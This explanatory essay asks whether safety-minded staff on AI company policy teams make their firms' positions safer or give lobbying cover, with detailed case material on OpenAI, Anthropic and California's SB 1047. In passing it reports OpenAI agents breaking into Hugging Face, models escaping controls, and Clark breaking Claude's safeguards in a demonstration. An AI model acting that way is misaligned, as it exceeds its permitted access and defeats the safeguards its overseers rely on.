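# Do safety-motivated staff on AI company policy teams advance safety or lend it cover?

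## What AI company policy teams do, and what is in dispute

AI company policy teams develop and present their employers' views on law and regulation. Some staff joined, or stay, mainly because they fear that advanced AI could do severe harm and hope to win better rules from inside the industry. People who share that fear disagree about whether this works. Supporters think these employees move powerful companies towards safer positions, while critics think they mostly make ordinary corporate lobbying look respectable.

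The employers are frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of their employees describe AI as extremely dangerous. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues who had not resigned agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of that outcome within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees tend to worry more.

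One feared route is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build stronger versions of itself before humans can understand them. People might then be unable to contain a system whose aims differed from human aims. Staff also worry about theft and misuse of powerful models. No scientific method can determine the odds, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out, so percentages like Hubinger's are personal judgements. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all did technical work. Their statements are good evidence of what people at the company fear, but much weaker evidence of what its lobbyists tell Congress.

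### Government affairs, policy research and technical safety

Government affairs staff deal with legislators and officials, and some register as lobbyists. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, focusing on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to federal disclosures reported in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Larger technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, about one for every two members of Congress.

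The sums do not show whether companies are lobbying for or against regulation. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a report from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, the head of an AI safety advocacy group complains that all of the money goes toward opposing regulation. The report also notes that company positions vary and that some companies favour more oversight.

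Policy research staff study how AI should be governed and may publish what they find. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute for this work under its co-founder Jack Clark, with teams that stress-test models, study how people use them and track their effect on jobs. Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly and use information that only the builders of frontier systems have. A separate Public Policy organisation handles subjects on which the company already has a position, including export controls, model transparency and energy costs.

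In practice the two kinds of work are closely connected. An Anthropic job advert describes a Central Policy team that maintains the company's positions. The team is separate from government relations and communications, but the advert calls it essential to both. It also works closely with the research teams. Google DeepMind advertised a post in "frontier AI safety and policy" whose holder would translate outside standards and oversight requirements into the company's internal safety work. The *Opportunities Board* of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, listed that post as a route to "direct high impact". Job titles therefore don't reliably show whether someone lobbies, does research or writes internal rules.

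Technical safety staff look for ways to make AI models follow human intentions, try to understand what happens inside them, and test them for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can test a safety method regardless of who invented it. Reputation matters much more in policy work, because a legislator with many other bills to read has to judge an argument partly by who is making it.

### The influence claim and the cover claim

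The *influence claim* is that safety-motivated staff make their employer's policy positions safer than they would otherwise be. The *cover claim* is that these staff lead people to trust their employer's lobbying more than its content deserves.

The influence claim and the cover claim can both be true of the same person, though people often argue as though one refuted the other. The influence claim is about what the company asks for, and the cover claim is about how carefully other people examine the request. For example, a policy employee might persuade a reluctant company to support mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents, while the company also wants an amendment that would shield it from lawsuits. The employee takes both proposals to a senator's aide, who has known the employee for years as someone worried about AI risk and so reads the amendment less closely than if a stranger had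 brought it. Without anyone having lied, the employee has improved the company's position on reporting and also made the amendment easier to pass.

The definitions are deliberately narrow. An employee who writes an admirable paper that the company would have published anyway has no influence in this sense. Nor is it cover when an aide trusts a sound proposal because a knowledgeable person vouches for it. The aide has made no mistake, and cover requires that people trust a proposal more than its content warrants.

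### Weighing one job

Judging whether such a person does good on balance requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if they had not held the job. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a staffer's presence makes the company 4 percentage points more likely to adopt a good position, and makes a harmful amendment 3 points more likely to pass. If the two outcomes matter equally, the net effect is +1 point, so the staffer does some good. If the good position has value V and the amendment does harm H, the net effect is 0.04V − 0.03H, which is positive only when H is less than one and a third times V.

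That margin is thin, and the assumption of equal importance is generous, because an amendment that passes is law and a company's position is not yet. If the company's backing would raise a good bill's chance of passing by 25 points, the staffer's 4 points of influence on the company would raise that chance by only 1 point (a quarter of 4), against 3 points of harm. The job would then do more harm than good if the bill and the amendment are equally important.

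Even the favourable answer of +1 does not mean that the person should take the job. If they could instead raise the chance of an equally good outcome by 2 points at a government institute, without causing any harm, the company job would be worse by a point.

There is also the matter of who else would have sat in the chair. A company that loses one candidate for a policy post usually hires another. The figures of 4 and 3 might arise like this:

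| Comparison (invented figures, in percentage points) | Good position | Harmful amendment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffer, compared with an empty post | +6 | +8 | −2 |
| Likely replacement, compared with an empty post | +2 | +5 | −3 |
| Staffer, compared with the replacement | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The staffer helps the amendment more than the good position when compared with an empty post, much as a critic would expect, but improves matters when compared with whoever would otherwise have the job. Both comparisons are correct, and much of the disagreement about these jobs comes from people making different ones.

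People disagree about how much weight the replacement deserves. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, rejected as weak the argument that harmful work makes no difference because somebody else would do it anyway. A job offer is some reason to think that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours also thought that replaceability is usually too hard to model to carry much weight, and that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself even if it would get done regardless. On that last view, the −2 in the table matters to the person deciding, whatever the replacement would have done.

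### Who argues what

Career advisers are the most ambivalent. 80,000 Hours's verdict on working at an AI company is "it's complicated". Its review, substantially revised in August 2024, draws on three surveys of people whom the organisation considers to have expertise. 80,000 Hours argues that some roles directly target the largest risks, so a person can reduce danger even at a company that increases it overall, and that insiders get better access to models, information and colleagues. It also thinks that one careful company can set an example. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of internal rules for safely rolling out its systems, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have created their own versions partly in response. But most jobs at these companies speed up the development of dangerous systems, and pay and company culture can make it harder to think clearly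 about the risk. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to avoid most roles, choose the company carefully and be ready to quit.

The advisers say little about policy staff in particular. They think governance staff often do useful work, and they credit the companies with helping bring about the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They present this as an impression, and it concerns whole companies more than particular employees. They also warn of a conflict of interest, because companies that help write AI policy are shaping the rules for themselves and their competitors.

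The review makes two other points that bear on policy jobs, though it does not apply them there. The first is that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason for joining. For safety-motivated policy staff, however, changing what the company decides to ask for is most of the reason to take the job. The second is a guess that protecting powerful models from theft helps however irresponsible the company is, but that the same is not true of communications work. Government affairs looks closer to communications, because its value depends heavily on what the company wants from the legislature.

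80,000 Hours is not a fully independent judge. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its more recent advice is more urgent, and *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear.

Critics regard a company's policy work as corporate lobbying, whatever the people who do it believe, and argue that a profit-seeking firm will not keep paying for proposals that would constrain it. Some direct their anger at career advisers. The essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* says that some of the jobs 80,000 Hours selected at these companies "look like policy lobbying roles" and do not focus on safety at all. Its author would rather see people with less talent join. In the table's terms, this assumes that a weaker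 and less reputable lobbyist does less harm than an able and sincere one.

Some staff who defend working inside an AI company accept that the company may help cause a catastrophe, but still think their own post does good. Hubinger, who works on the technical side, says Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The defenders' main argument is that some useful things can be done only by a company at the frontier, or carry more weight when it does them. Such a company can report dangers it finds in its own systems. It can also support a rule that will cost it money, which makes it harder for other companies to dismiss the rule as unworkable. Someone inside has to argue for doing these things, and the defenders would rather it be someone who cares about the outcome.

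### Why evidence is scarce, and what would count

Most of the arguments that would settle the question are made in confidential meetings and documents. US law requires lobbyists to report how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on and which parts of government they contacted, but not which side they took. An entry for "AI safety standards" could therefore mean the lobbyist asked for strict standards or for none.

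Safety-motivated staff's successes are hard to see, because a company that changes its mind after an internal fight will usually present the new position as its own considered choice. Comparing companies does not solve this problem, because leaders who care about safety tend both to hire safety-motivated staff and to take safer positions. The staff may then look influential when they mostly reflect what the leaders already wanted.

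Testimony from current and former staff can also mislead. People who resign are more likely than their colleagues to have lost the arguments that mattered to them, and they may underrate what others achieved. Those who stay tend to have the opposite bias, and 80,000 Hours warns that employees are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company, so some of what they knew did not become public.

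Good evidence that safety-motivated staff influence company positions would start with a dated record showing that the company meant to take one position, particular employees objected, and it then took a safer one. The evidence would be stronger if the new position required the company to give something up and its lobbyists argued for the same thing in private. One career adviser similarly recommends judging companies by whether they make sacrifices, not just by their statements. Open disagreements between staff and their employer, such as those over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024, are useful because they show how the two sides' views differ. Evidence that a company's positions follow its commercial interest regardless of who works on them would count against the claim.

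The cover claim would gain support if officials scrutinized a proposal less because of who brought it and missed a flaw that closer reading would have caught. It would also gain support if a company praised regulation through its most trusted staff while other lobbyists worked to weaken the same bill, especially if the trusted staff had no say in the effort to weaken it. An experiment could test the mechanism more directly. Researchers would give legislative aides the same flawed draft amendment, under the name of either a respected safety advocate or an ordinary company lobbyist, and count how many in each group find the flaw.

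## How a company's position on a bill is made and where staff can change it

AI companies' job adverts describe in some detail the work of deciding a company's position on a bill. They list duties but no procedure, so the order of the steps and who can overrule whom are partly inferred.

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill that would require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 24 hours, pay an outside auditor every year, and accept liability for any catastrophe their models cause.

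### Following the bill through the company

The process starts when someone at the company notices the bill. Anthropic's *Legislative Analyst* advert describes a job tracking incoming legislation that might affect the company and analyzing it quickly and reliably. Whoever writes the first summary can help a bill by explaining the danger it addresses before listing the burdens it creates. They can hardly hide a bill they dislike, because the company's lobbyists will hear of it too. The head of policy decides how much attention a bill gets.

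Lawyers then work out what the text would oblige the company to do. OpenAI has advertised for a lawyer to analyse proposed AI laws and help develop positions with Global Affairs, its name for the policy team. Engineers can tell the lawyers whether the company could detect and investigate an incident within 24 hours. Lawyers tend to plan for the worst reading of a vague phrase, and a policy staffer who knows the systems can soften their advice by suggesting that the company propose a clearer definition of "serious incident" instead of opposing the bill outright. The general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) will normally prevail on how much legal risk the liability clause creates.

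The company also has to estimate what the bill would cost it. Audit fees are fairly easy to estimate, but the cost of delaying a new model is much harder. Anthropic's analyst helps to weigh bills against the company's development timelines. A policy staffer can add costs that an engineering estimate leaves out, such as losses after a serious accident or the expense of following different rules in fifty states. Finance and product leaders control the budgets and may reject those figures.

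Meanwhile, the company talks to the rest of the industry. The duties in OpenAI's *U.S. State Policy & Partnerships Manager, Global Affairs* advert include coordinating with consultants and trade associations, and Anthropic's *External Affairs, Director Federal Policy Coalitions* post involves recruiting partners for advocacy campaigns. A trade association speaks for many firms, so it may attack the senator's bill while a member company says nothing. Staff can press the association to leave the reporting clause alone, or urge their own company to dissent in public. But the other members can outvote their company, and its executives may be content to let the association take the unpopular position.

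A company's position on a bill becomes harder to change once someone writes it down. Anthropic's analyst turns policy ideas into model legislation because, the company says, proposals that sound good in conversation often turn out to have problems when written out. Anthropic's *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* post involves getting lobbyists, lawyers, communications staff and researchers to agree on contested positions by "moderating dissent, calling the question" and recording the outcome. The company wants someone who "prioritizes closure over deliberation". At OpenAI, the *Public Policy Manager, Global Affairs* sets out the main decisions, trade-offs and disagreements. A safety-motivated person in either of the last two jobs can make sure that executives see "support if amended" as an option beside "oppose". Staff who object late may find that the decision has already been made.

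Wording at this stage can affect what a law requires. In an August letter to California, OpenAI (2025) favoured having companies adhere to "global and federal safety ecosystems". A statute using that phrase could create new duties or merely recognise ones that companies had already accepted elsewhere, depending on how it defined the phrase.

Executives approve the company's position. At this stage staff can mostly just inform them, and Anthropic describes gathering federal policy intelligence as a way "to inform executive decision-making". Staff can stop a bad line only by persuading someone senior. The chief executive can overrule everyone else and can also change the position by speaking. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders while the company was still preparing a policy framework, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps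 policy framework*.

The last stage is bargaining with the bill's sponsor. The company's lobbyist might offer to support audits and a 72-hour deadline if the senator drops liability. A staffer who takes part can tell colleagues which concessions would defeat the bill's purpose and which would only reduce paperwork, but executives have usually set the limits in advance. OpenAI published some of its limits in July 2026 in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, which lists incident reporting and independent audits among the essential elements of a state law and warns that going further risks "policy creep". The senator can refuse the offer, and the governor can rewrite or veto whatever the two sides agree.

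### Four sources of influence

A policy staffer's power in this process comes from technical knowledge, control of the draft, legislators' trust and access to the chief executive, and few people have all four.

Technical knowledge counts most while the company is still working out what a bill means and whether the danger is real. *Corporate Perceptions of Climate Science* (Levy and Rothenberg, 2012) found that company scientists at two US carmakers influenced how their firms saw and responded to climate science during the industry's early dealings with the issue. AI policy researchers similarly carry ideas between a research community and an employer. But an expert can convince a company that a risk exists without convincing it to accept an expensive law.

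The person who drafts the company's position may know less about the risk than several of the people they consult. For its strategic advisory post, Anthropic prefers at least eight years in work such as public affairs, consulting or campaigns, and treats deep AI policy expertise as "a plus, not a prerequisite". The drafter's choices tend to survive unless a superior objects, because busy executives are more likely to edit a document than to start again.

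Legislators' trust takes longer to build. In 2023 Jack Clark, then head of Anthropic's policy team, wrote that the team tried to give impartial advice, including points unfavourable to Anthropic, and to accept every meeting request, whatever the person's rank. One reason was that, as the stakes rose, policymakers would probably listen more to companies that had "showed up" before it was strategic. When Clark demonstrated the company's model, Claude, he also broke its safeguards to show how weak they were. A staffer whom legislators trust can warn colleagues that an amendment would lose the company a senator's goodwill, but that trust can also help the company get the amendment passed.

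Access to the chief executive can make up for weakness in the other three. Someone who speaks to Altman every day does not need to control the draft, because they can get it changed. An expert without that access depends on a manager to pass the argument on, and the manager may weaken it or leave it out.

### How staff win over their superiors

Management researchers call the way employees get their superiors to notice and act on a concern "issue selling". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarises a 2001 study that asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital about their successful and failed attempts. The managers presented an issue as a business case or tied it to other goals, involved colleagues and superiors, and paid attention to formal channels and timing. A staffer who wanted the company to accept the senator's audits might present them as protection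 against fifty conflicting state laws, recruit the head of security, and raise the matter before the lawyers wrote their memo. The study covers one organisation and relies on people's memories, so it is better evidence of what managers try than of what works.

The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* passes on advice to tailor a pitch to the goals and values of its audience, but this also has a drawback. A safety-motivated employee who pitches audits as a way to save money may persuade the company to support them, but the company then has little reason to continue if they turn out to be expensive.

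Much depends on the people at the top. In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked middle managers what made it seem a good time to raise an issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture.

Political science offers some support for the idea that a company's policy staff shape what it wants. In *Nature or Nurture?*, Martin (1995) examined how US firms responded to proposals for national health reform. Rising health costs burdened many of them, but economic interest alone could not explain why their responses differed. In-house policy expertise, participation in policy groups and the legacy of earlier policies also mattered. Martin still regarded the primacy of economic concerns as "very real", and argued that these institutional factors explain how companies interpret and act on them. That leaves room for staff to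 influence a company's position, especially where its interest is unclear, but less room where a bill would obviously cost it a great deal.

### Why details move more easily than core interests

Changing the senator's 24-hour deadline to 72 hours might need the agreement of one lawyer and one security manager. Accepting liability for catastrophes would concern the general counsel, the finance chief, the chief executive and probably the board and investors. If each person independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, a change that needs two people succeeds 64% of the time, and one that needs six succeeds about 26% of the time. The real gap is probably wider, because people are less likely to agree when the sums are large.

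Details can still decide whether a law works. If a law requires companies to report "serious incidents" but defines them as events that kill someone, a company doesn't have to report that a model escaped its controls and did no damage. An employee who gets that definition widened may achieve more than one who spends a year arguing about liability.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is hard to reconcile with the rule that a company's core interests stay fixed. After its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI proposed expanding the requirements of SB 53, California's AI transparency law. The expanded requirements would be burdensome. Fortune (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's account, its own tighter security had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

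By then, however, OpenAI was already paying for the safeguards, and a law could make its rivals pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the proposal could push costs onto independent developers and smaller start-ups that are less able to absorb them. The break-in had also made weak security look more expensive. The case qualifies the rule by showing that a company can change its position on a core matter when events change its interests. An outsider cannot tell from the proposal whether policy staff pressed for it or executives ordered it. Staff do have a chance to shape the company's position in a crisis, because the company needs one within days and is likely to use one that somebody has already drafted.

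Specific first-hand accounts of a policy employee changing a company's position on a bill are hard to find. Clark's account covers what his team asked of government, such as better safety measurement through NIST, the US standards agency, and wider access to computing for researchers. It does not describe the team persuading Anthropic to change its position. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage recalls influencing OpenAI's publication rules instead, several versions of which he helped write as a policy researcher. He left in October 2024 partly because the limits on publishing had become too much for him.

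### From Makanju to Lehane

OpenAI's change of policy chief in 2024 shows how much staff depend on the person above them. Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official and Meta executive, led the company's efforts to educate and charm policymakers after ChatGPT launched. In May 2023 she sat behind Altman in the Senate as he proposed licensing developers of large language models, a position he has since retreated from. One former Biden administration official called her "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety", Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.

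Her successor, Chris Lehane, had worked in the Clinton White House, fought housing regulation for Airbnb, and set up Fairshake, a super PAC that helped defeat critics of the crypto industry. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.) Lehane advised Altman when OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, joined the company early the next year, and by August had replaced Makanju as head of global policy. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI had moved Makanju to a less prominent role against her will. The company would not discuss personnel with Lapowsky, but in 2024, according to TechStory, it said it was restructuring the global affairs team for a new phase of growth.

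The method became more combative. Lehane told an audience at Amherst College that opponents who attack should have to pay "some type of price", at least by having their motives exposed. During his tenure OpenAI has fought state regulation and subpoenaed nonprofits that opposed its conversion to a for-profit. When the child-safety group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure in California, OpenAI introduced a narrower rival, which the group called a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo". The two later agreed on a joint measure. Lehane also wrote in a memo that a moratorium on data centres could prove to be the 2028 version of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*).

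OpenAI disputes much of the criticism. It told Lapowsky that its lawyers, not Lehane, control legal discovery, and its strategy chief called the subpoenas routine. Its spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company relies on technical input when it forms policy positions and Lehane had pushed to hire a former Commerce Department chief economist. She defended the rival ballot measure by saying that protecting children is urgent.

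OpenAI's role in Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI rules, is also disputed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund the group, and Lapowsky reports that its founders created it with Lehane's input. OpenAI replies in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it does not direct the group, that Brockman acts in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group speaks for it. The company asks people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly, which leaves out whatever its lobbyists ask for in private meetings.

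Lehane did not cause every change. OpenAI says it opposed SB 1047, which some of its own staff supported, before he formally took the policy job. Altman's return and the company's growth could explain both the harder line and the choice of Lehane to run it. Still, the new leadership seems to have mattered to the staff under it. The former employee described a widening divide between researchers and a policy team that had "gone too far off leash", and said that Lehane's growing influence contributed to some safety-focused departures. This is one anonymous person's account, but it fits what Dutton and colleagues heard from middle managers. By this account, the policy leadership stopped listening to researchers whose technical knowledge was as good as before.

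A combative policy chief can still back stricter rules. In 2026 Lehane's team at OpenAI endorsed an Illinois approach that includes mandatory outside audits. Even Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, was "pleasantly surprised", according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

Anthropic nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, partly because Trump officials were annoyed that it had hired Biden staffers. Varnham O'Regan reports that the company changed course after further internal discussion and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

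### OpenAI's policy hiring in 2026

OpenAI had planned to open its first Washington office at the start of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and spent the year recruiting people with political experience. In January, Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, became vice president of global policy (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job*, 2026). Three state policy specialists joined in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*: Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's policy work in New York and is the daughter of the Senate minority leader; Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican policy veteran from Meta; and Thomas MacLellan, a cyber policy specialist.

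In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as a senior counsellor on national security. It also hired Uber's president, Jill Hazelbaker, to run communications, a post that had been vacant for ten months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*). The Straits Times reported the departure of Sanghyun Lee, who had led policy work across much of the Asia-Pacific region (2026, *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*).

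Most of these recruits bring contacts and the trust of officials, and their careers give little indication of whether they worry about catastrophic risk. OpenAI has kept some room for people who do, since one of its adverts is for a public policy manager who can specialise in AI safety. But in another, for a junior external affairs post, it asks for engagement with outsiders that is "accurate, thoughtful, and useful to the business".

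The larger state team serves a strategy that Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which big states adopt similar rules until they amount to a national standard. Controlling the draft matters more under this strategy, because a definition that one employee improves in the first state may spread to several others. Staff also have less freedom later, because an employee who wants to accept a stronger clause in the fourth state has to argue against the company's whole case for uniform laws.

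## California's SB 1047: company positions and staff dissent in 2024

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Outsiders usually have to guess what an AI company asked legislators for, but OpenAI and Anthropic set out their positions on SB 1047 in signed letters, and Anthropic listed the changes it wanted clause by clause. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also took their own public position.

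### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that built an app on another company's model would normally have fallen outside both definitions. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

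The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

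Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down fully. The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers and when it would order a shutdown, and to publish a redacted copy. It had to test the model before release and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because each company wrote its own protocol, the bill's effect depended heavily on how courts would read the general duty to take "reasonable care".

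From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The theft or escape of a model could count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later breaches. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $10 million for the first breach and $30 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

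Under the bill's broad whistleblower rules, employees could go to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that their company was breaking its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law. The rules also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks, and required developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

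### How the bill changed

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, the bill's author, loosened its central standard more than once. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a law firm summary of the original text, describes a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably believe that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. By July the bill required tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. The August version required reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a developer has to do what a careful developer would do but need not be confident of the result.

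Wiener made the largest changes on 15 August, as the bill went through the Assembly Appropriations Committee. He removed a penalty for perjury and dropped plans for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported. Developers would send their safety documents to the attorney general instead. The existing Government Operations Agency would take over some of the planned regulator's work, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve its regulations.

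The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. The Senate agreed the next day by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Scott Wiener's office.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose the bill

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely but objected mainly that the rules should be federal. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, who signed the letter, argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small number of specialists. He added that differing state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He said states could still legislate on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

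According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill". That is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. But Kwon did not argue that any safety duty was impossible to meet, and proposed no amendments.

The federal argument had some merit, because a single regulator with access to classified information would be better placed to judge a weapons risk than fifty attorneys general. But Congress had no comparable law close to passing. Kwon pointed instead to bills on research and education, the companies' voluntary commitments, and the 2023 executive order, which was soon to be revoked. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached the opposite conclusion from Kwon's. He wrote to Newsom that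 such risks might in theory belong with the federal government, but that Congress would probably not act in time.

Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on innovation in open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. He called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Meta declined to discuss the August amendments. Google also opposed the bill.

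Business groups took a harder line than Kwon. After the bill was amended, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged Assembly members to vote no, arguing that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. The coalition behind the alert said many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which suggests that they included large AI developers. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and liability "regardless of culpability". But the final text required reasonable care, not a guarantee.

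Not every large company joined in. Microsoft took no position, while Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill.

### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic first refused to support SB 1047, then four weeks later judged it probably worth having. Hank Dempsey, who led the company's state and local policy work, sent its July letter, headed "support if amended". In the letter, Anthropic (2024) endorsed what Dempsey called the bill's "safety core": companies should have a protocol, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. Dempsey promised support if the legislature made every change on Anthropic's list, and said the company might or might not support the bill if legislators made only some of them.

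Anthropic's main request concerned *pre-harm enforcement*, the state's power to punish a company for poor precautions before any harm occurs. The company wanted the state to let developers choose their own precautions and hold them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong ones. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. Dempsey accepted that a laptop maker should not be held responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI developers have a greater duty because they can train their systems to refuse.

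A comparison of Dempsey's main requests with the final text gives a mixed result:

| Anthropic's request in July | In the final bill? |
|---|---|
| Confine pre-harm enforcement to missing or neglected protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly. Fines for breaking the safety duties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek an injunction over any breach |
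| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Delete rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Delete identity checks on cloud customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No |
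| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the company's protocol, and exclude contractors | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No |
| Delete the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | No |

In the August letter, Anthropic (2024) put the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He thought the burden on companies like Anthropic looked feasible, but he still worried about the rules for auditors and about injunctions, and he never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

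Anthropic's whistleblower request deserves more attention than it received. An employee might think that the company's protocol is too weak, and that a model which passes every test in it could still help someone make a biological weapon. The final bill would have protected that employee's report to the attorney general. Anthropic's version would have added no protection in this case, because the company had neither lied about the protocol nor broken it. Dempsey's stated fear was that spurious complaints would leak trade secrets, and the proposal left existing labour law in place. Even so, Anthropic's leaders shared their employees' fears about AI, yet the company was asking the state to protect fewer of those employees' disclosures.

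### Two readings of the amendments

In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Wiener said the amendments were meant largely to improve the bill's prospects with lawmakers and Newsom when the state had a large budget deficit, and added, "I would not agree to amendments that would make it weak." Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports that Wiener also told TechCrunch the changes addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

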